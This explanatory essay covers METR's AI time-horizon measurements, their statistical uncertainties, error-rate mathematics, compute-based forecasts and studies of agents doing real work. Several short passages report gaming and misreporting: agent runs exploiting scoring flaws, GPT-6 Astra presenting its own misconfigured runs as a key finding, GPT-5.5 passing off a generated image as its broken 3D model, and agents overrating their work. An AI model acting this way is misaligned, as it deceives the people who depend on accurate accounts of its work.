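2. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three experts take one, two and four hours, it is a two-hour task.
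3. An agent attempts each task six times, without help, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
5. They read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, which can be written as

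chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80% success on METR's original tasks. Those two points imply that b is about 1.37, which determines the rest of the curve. For a two-hour task, t/h is 120/55, or 2.18, and raising that to the power 1.37 gives 2.91. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + 2.91), or 26%.

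For the later Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Its b is therefore about 0.58, a much shallower curve:

| Human time for the task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 91% |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 26% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 43% |

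Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew fivefold, but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. Nearly all the improvement was on long tasks.

The top row looks wrong, since the newer model is unlikely to be worse at five-minute tasks. METR attributes this kind of error to strong models occasionally failing very easy tasks. The fitting procedure can account for those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

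### What a time horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code faster and look fewer things up. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

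The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job an agent can do. METR's experts come to each task as a new employee or freelancer would, without knowing the project. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need far less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

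A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that an agent always completes half of them, or that it completes each of them in half of its attempts. METR found something in between for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

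This limits how much retrying can make up for unreliability. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, four attempts would produce at least one success on only about 65% of tasks.

### The record from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

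Horizons have grown greatly since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the figures below, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the last.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
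| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or about once every six months. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

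In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the apparent rate of progress:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

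METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their original scores in both columns. The recent trend steepened because METR's estimates for the same models changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the doubling time partly depends on which tasks researchers include.

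Such differences can shift a forecast by months. An increase from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week would take about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 197 days, and about seven and a half months if it doubles every 131 days.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers can locate a horizon only if the agent fails some tasks, and the longest tasks in the collection take a person only about 30 hours.

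### How uncertain the estimates are

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

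The human times are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. In its analysis, 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. When METR capped task times at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. A statistical adjustment for noise lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, although METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

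METR's method can also understate time horizons, because it averages only the successful human attempts and excludes people who gave up or failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

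Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is twice as long too, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that grows with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger experts attempt the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but METR's public data can't settle whether it did.

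*Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's essay for Transformer, goes much further, arguing that the human completion times come from a tiny and biased sample of the researchers' peers and that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. METR describes its experts as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That reasonably answers the charge that they were unskilled, but doesn't show that they were representative. Still, a biased sample would mainly affect the level of the time horizons, and could hardly account for their rise from seconds to hours.

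*How to game the METR plot* makes a separate criticism, that steady doubling follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve, because each additional task a model solves raises its horizon by a similar proportion. The choice of curve does help turn a rise in the number of solved tasks into exponential growth, but the horizon would stop growing if new models stopped solving more tasks. METR tried reasonable alternatives to its curve, and they lowered recent 50% horizons by at most 35%.

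Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship bends somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling may therefore be easier to achieve at one end of the scale than at the other. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that models fail at some tasks people find easy, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly do others that would take a person an extremely long time.

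### Why METR uses a 50% success rate

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. He argues that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. He adds that plenty of METR's existing tasks are still too hard for Claude Mythos Preview when the required success rate is 80%.

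METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects similar growth at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% doesn't work either, because it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes and Opus 4.5 one of about seven seconds, even though Opus 4.5 is the stronger model.

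Marcus's practical point still holds despite the reply. Two horizons can double at the same rate while one remains a tenth of the other, and someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised usually needs to know the shorter one.

Marcus also notes that the graph does not show where the gains came from, and he suspects that many came from tools and surrounding software instead of larger models. A horizon measures the whole agent, which includes both the model and the software around it. When METR moved to different testing software in January, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower, though the other three models it compared did not. A rising horizon is therefore evidence that agents can do more alone, whatever the cause, but only indirect evidence about the effect of more training data and connections.

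### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program can score every task, which leaves less need for judgement. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and in very few does a mistake have serious consequences. No manager answers questions or changes the goal halfway through, so even a very long horizon would not show how much supervision an agent needs on an ordinary project.

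METR accepts most of this. In its first paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the result as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR has also measured time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from inside AI companies to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

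For very well-specified software, however, the measured horizon may understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Either project would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. A single number for each agent hides differences this large between kinds of work.

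### METR's update of November 2026

METR tried to address the shortage of long tasks and the lack of messy ones in an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks, as well as more open-ended work.

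Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but they did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems. Researchers at METR, which designs such tests itself, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet this minimum standard and still not be worth using.

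The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning relies on answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a proposed test would teach researchers anything. This also makes performance on such tasks hard to measure. METR can time a person who repairs a program and check that the repair works, but judging a research idea takes expert opinion and sometimes months of waiting. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

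These results matter for independent operation because an agent working alone has to make such judgements itself. An agent that can write and debug any test it is given, but can't tell which tests are worth building, still needs a person to choose its tasks. METR's graph could keep rising for some time without that changing, because the people who write METR's tasks have already decided what the agent should do and how to recognise success.

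## From fewer errors per step to longer unaided work

The step from greater ability to longer unaided work has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

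For p = 0.99, that is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. The same calculation works for other success rates:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts an agent's mistakes to a tenth and lets it complete tasks ten times as long. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. That halving may still take a lot of compute. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, as loss does, each doubling of task length multiplies the required compute by the same factor.

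Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that progress can look slower than it is. For an agent's 50% length to double repeatedly from one step to 64, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who tested only single steps would see the gains shrink to about one percentage point, even though the length doubled each time.

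The formula can also support a pessimistic argument, because for any p below 1, p^n approaches zero as tasks get longer. Sinha and colleagues note that their assumptions resemble those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose slides for a 2023 debate include one headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Optimists and pessimists agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how far p can rise and whether a single mistake has to make the whole task fail.

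### Long tasks with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep working on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiment, the models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

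The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of a mistake would have taken 69 turns to reach about 50%.

Larger models worked correctly for much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law. The extra parameters can't have helped by storing more facts, since the prompt contained every fact the task needed. Combining several parallel answers from a model did not produce the same gain. This is fairly direct evidence that more connections can help a model work unaided for longer, even when a smaller model can already do the task's single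 steps reliably.

The formula failed in one respect, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The growing record might be harder to process, or a model might make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To tell these apart, they replaced the record of previous turns with an artificial one, varied its share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

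Both causes were real. With a fully correct record, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Mistakes in the record lowered accuracy further, including in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another wrong sum. Larger networks are better at picking up such patterns, so adding parameters does not fix the problem.

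Written reasoning stopped earlier errors from causing new ones, at least on this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, because the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Deleting the old turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers only partly worked.

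Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many additions each could do while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

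The newest models in the paper date from 2025, so these counts don't show the limits of current models. The task is also artificial, since a real agent would write a short program to do the sums, and most real tasks can be done correctly in several ways. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long unaided work. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one that involves shopping on a simulated website.

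### A constant rate of failure

Outside an experiment like this, nobody can say how many steps a task has. Toby Ord avoids the problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by measuring tasks in the minutes a person would need, as METR does. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in METR's first paper, which corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per human minute. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 0.1%.

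On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also fixes how much shorter the horizon becomes when someone demands more reliability:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents take about four years to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another two years.

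Ord fitted this curve by eye to METR's 2025 results and found that it matched about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers where his has one. METR's first paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The other published figures for that model put the ratio at slightly more than a third. Ord's predicted ratio lies between the two.

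People fit the curve less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also noted that METR's curve for people combines strong and weak performers, which alone would make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

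### Why the gap between 50% and 80% is now wider

Recent models no longer fit the constant-rate prediction either. If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 it is about eleven times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing would then be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

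Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, and that neither failure rate changes during a task. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 55 minutes, more than five times its 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. It fails 19% of tasks in the first ten minutes, but of the tasks still running after an hour, it fails only 4% in the next ten minutes. The failure rate seems to fall because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

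In Zhao's model, whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a two-hour task once, however much the tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Two passes at one hour are more likely than one pass at two hours if the rate rises as the agent works, and less likely if it falls.

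Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with a clearly falling failure rate. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. On the enlarged set of tasks from January 2026, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rely on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the same result would appear if human time were only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to settle the question, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

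There is good evidence that difficulty varies a great deal between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent passed every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Zhao also cites work by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks shifted the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

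OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show the same thing in real work:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fell much less on the longer tasks than they would have if the failure rate were constant and the tasks alike. In that case, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, to 5% in March and 21% in October. The type of work mattered more than that difference in length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

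Part of the wide gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons may also be an artefact of strong models occasionally failing very easy tasks. Without such failures, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about four times its 80% horizon instead of eleven times. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons no longer grew together as they once had, and reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figure.

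Recovering from errors affects how long a task an agent can complete more than it affects this gap. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then end in a fatal error, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes just as many mistakes. Recovery works best where mistakes are easy to notice, such as when a program fails its tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's collection, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. These kinds of work also differ in other ways, but a difference of around fiftyfold for the same agents is hard to explain by a fixed error rate per step.

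The simple formula correctly predicts that agents that make fewer errors can complete longer tasks, but an agent's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to how long it can work unaided on another. If failures are concentrated in particular tasks, a company can find out which tasks the agent nearly always completes, leave it to do those alone, and supervise the rest.

### Linking time horizon to compute

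Whitfill and colleagues first examined how the length of tasks a model can complete, its time horizon, varies with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes with essentially the same methods. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks. On a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

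The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which left the largest with little data for its size. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to correct for this. The comparison is useful because it holds the training method roughly fixed, which METR's graph of successive models does not. But it covers only two families of fairly old models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

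A straight line on these scales means that each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of compute, which is what the formula for errors per step gives if errors follow a power law. To turn this into a forecast, the researchers also need to account for better methods. They assume that methods improve through experiments, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's compute, the result is

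future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where growth means a percentage rate. If compute starts to grow at half its former rate, a horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI, which projects that its compute will keep growing at a similar rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. If the past trend continued, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. The delay grows to seven years at 80% success, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth would have to come after the slowdown.

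These dates depend heavily on the assumption that compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues show that including research labour in the model changes nothing if that labour grows as fast as compute. But if AI systems supply the labour, it might grow much faster, and they say their forecast holds only until that happens.

Some evidence also suggests that time horizons no longer grow at the same rate as compute. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the longer period, Whitfill and colleagues found that horizons and compute both grew three- to fourfold a year. If compute growth did not speed up as well, companies were getting more from each unit of compute, probably through reinforcement learning. The essay's author treats this gain as temporary, but if it is permanent, the forecast delays are too long.

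### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, originally based its dates for automated programming on METR's time horizons, but by August it had grown dissatisfied with this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as compute and methods improve. Beyond some length, tasks might stop getting much harder, since a person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one. The group therefore began to look at how much AI speeds up programmers and at AI companies' revenue.

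In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier, mainly because METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this they infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

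All the forecasters behind the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

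The group used several methods, and they give somewhat different dates:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to scenarios in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, gives a median of February 2027.

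This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's figures. METR's range for the acceleration went as low as 1.3 times, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much", and reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence. thezvi finds the change of direction reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and notes that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date a lot.

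Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil traces the disagreement mainly to the premise of a "software-only singularity", in which a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of human data. Better AI uses these more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it peters out. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

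Whitfill and colleagues assume the same loop does not occur, so their delays are not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates. The milestones also differ. An AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success on software tasks falls far short of replacing the best researchers, and an AI that replaces researchers might still be unable to do many other jobs. Kokotajlo expects this second gap to close quickly, because automated researchers would soon remove remaining weaknesses such as the need for so much training data.

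Both sides have evidence. Anthropic's speed-up without a matching rise in training compute favours the loop, though undisclosed spending on experiments could explain part of the speed-up. Naam's data count against the early dates. Between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The data cover only one company over four months, but they measure work that a superhuman AI researcher would have to do reliably.

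If Kokotajlo is right, the largest gains in unaided work would come while computing power and human text stayed roughly fixed. The popular explanation would then be right that models come to work longer unaided, but wrong about why. Progress would still depend on scale if Whitfill and colleagues are right, because even the better methods depend on how much computing power a company can buy.

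## What independent operation needs besides ability

Independent operation requires more than the ability to complete long tasks, which the last step of the argument treats as enough. The agent must also produce results that nobody has to correct, learn the particulars of the job, and stay within what the person who assigned it intended. That person must also be willing to let the agent act. Further scaling may supply some of these conditions but has little bearing on others.

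### Work that nobody has to correct

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade each result by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work.

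The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a cluttered chart.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

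A model that averages 82% can still be far from working independently, because it may make errors in most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. A similar gap appears in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks whose results a program can check. The leading model on that benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

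*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best agent at first scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

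Part of this rise may come from a better set-up. The testers gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. They added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The results can still be badly wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was a malformed, untextured mass.

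The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, to save the cost of human evaluators, and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. But the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. To catch something like the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and agents are worst at operating that kind of software. An agent working alone has to decide for itself when a job is finished, so more time won't help it much if it can't tell good work from bad.

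Agents' success rate on these freelance projects did not fall as the time a person needs to complete them rose. Agents finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as coding or digital art, but they could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, tasks a professional does quickly. So a longer time horizon on METR's software tasks poorly predicts which freelance projects an agent can take over.

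Better models will probably close much of the gap in quality. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and similar benchmarks would not imply that AI can do a whole profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In these tasks, as in METR's, someone has already decided what the agent should do.

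### Choosing what to work on

Deciding which work is worth doing is harder to test, and the best evidence comes from AI research. METR's judgement tasks pointed to a weakness here, and OpenAI's staff describe a similar one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the company's own figures, reports that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

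AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test. The researchers gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the results. The researchers tentatively concluded from this very small sample that open-ended research remains difficult for agents.

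Anthropic has measured a smaller part of research judgement. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company showed models the record of a research session up to the point where a person had taken a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is progress in about half a year, but it doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments when they had gone wrong. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

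### Learning on the job

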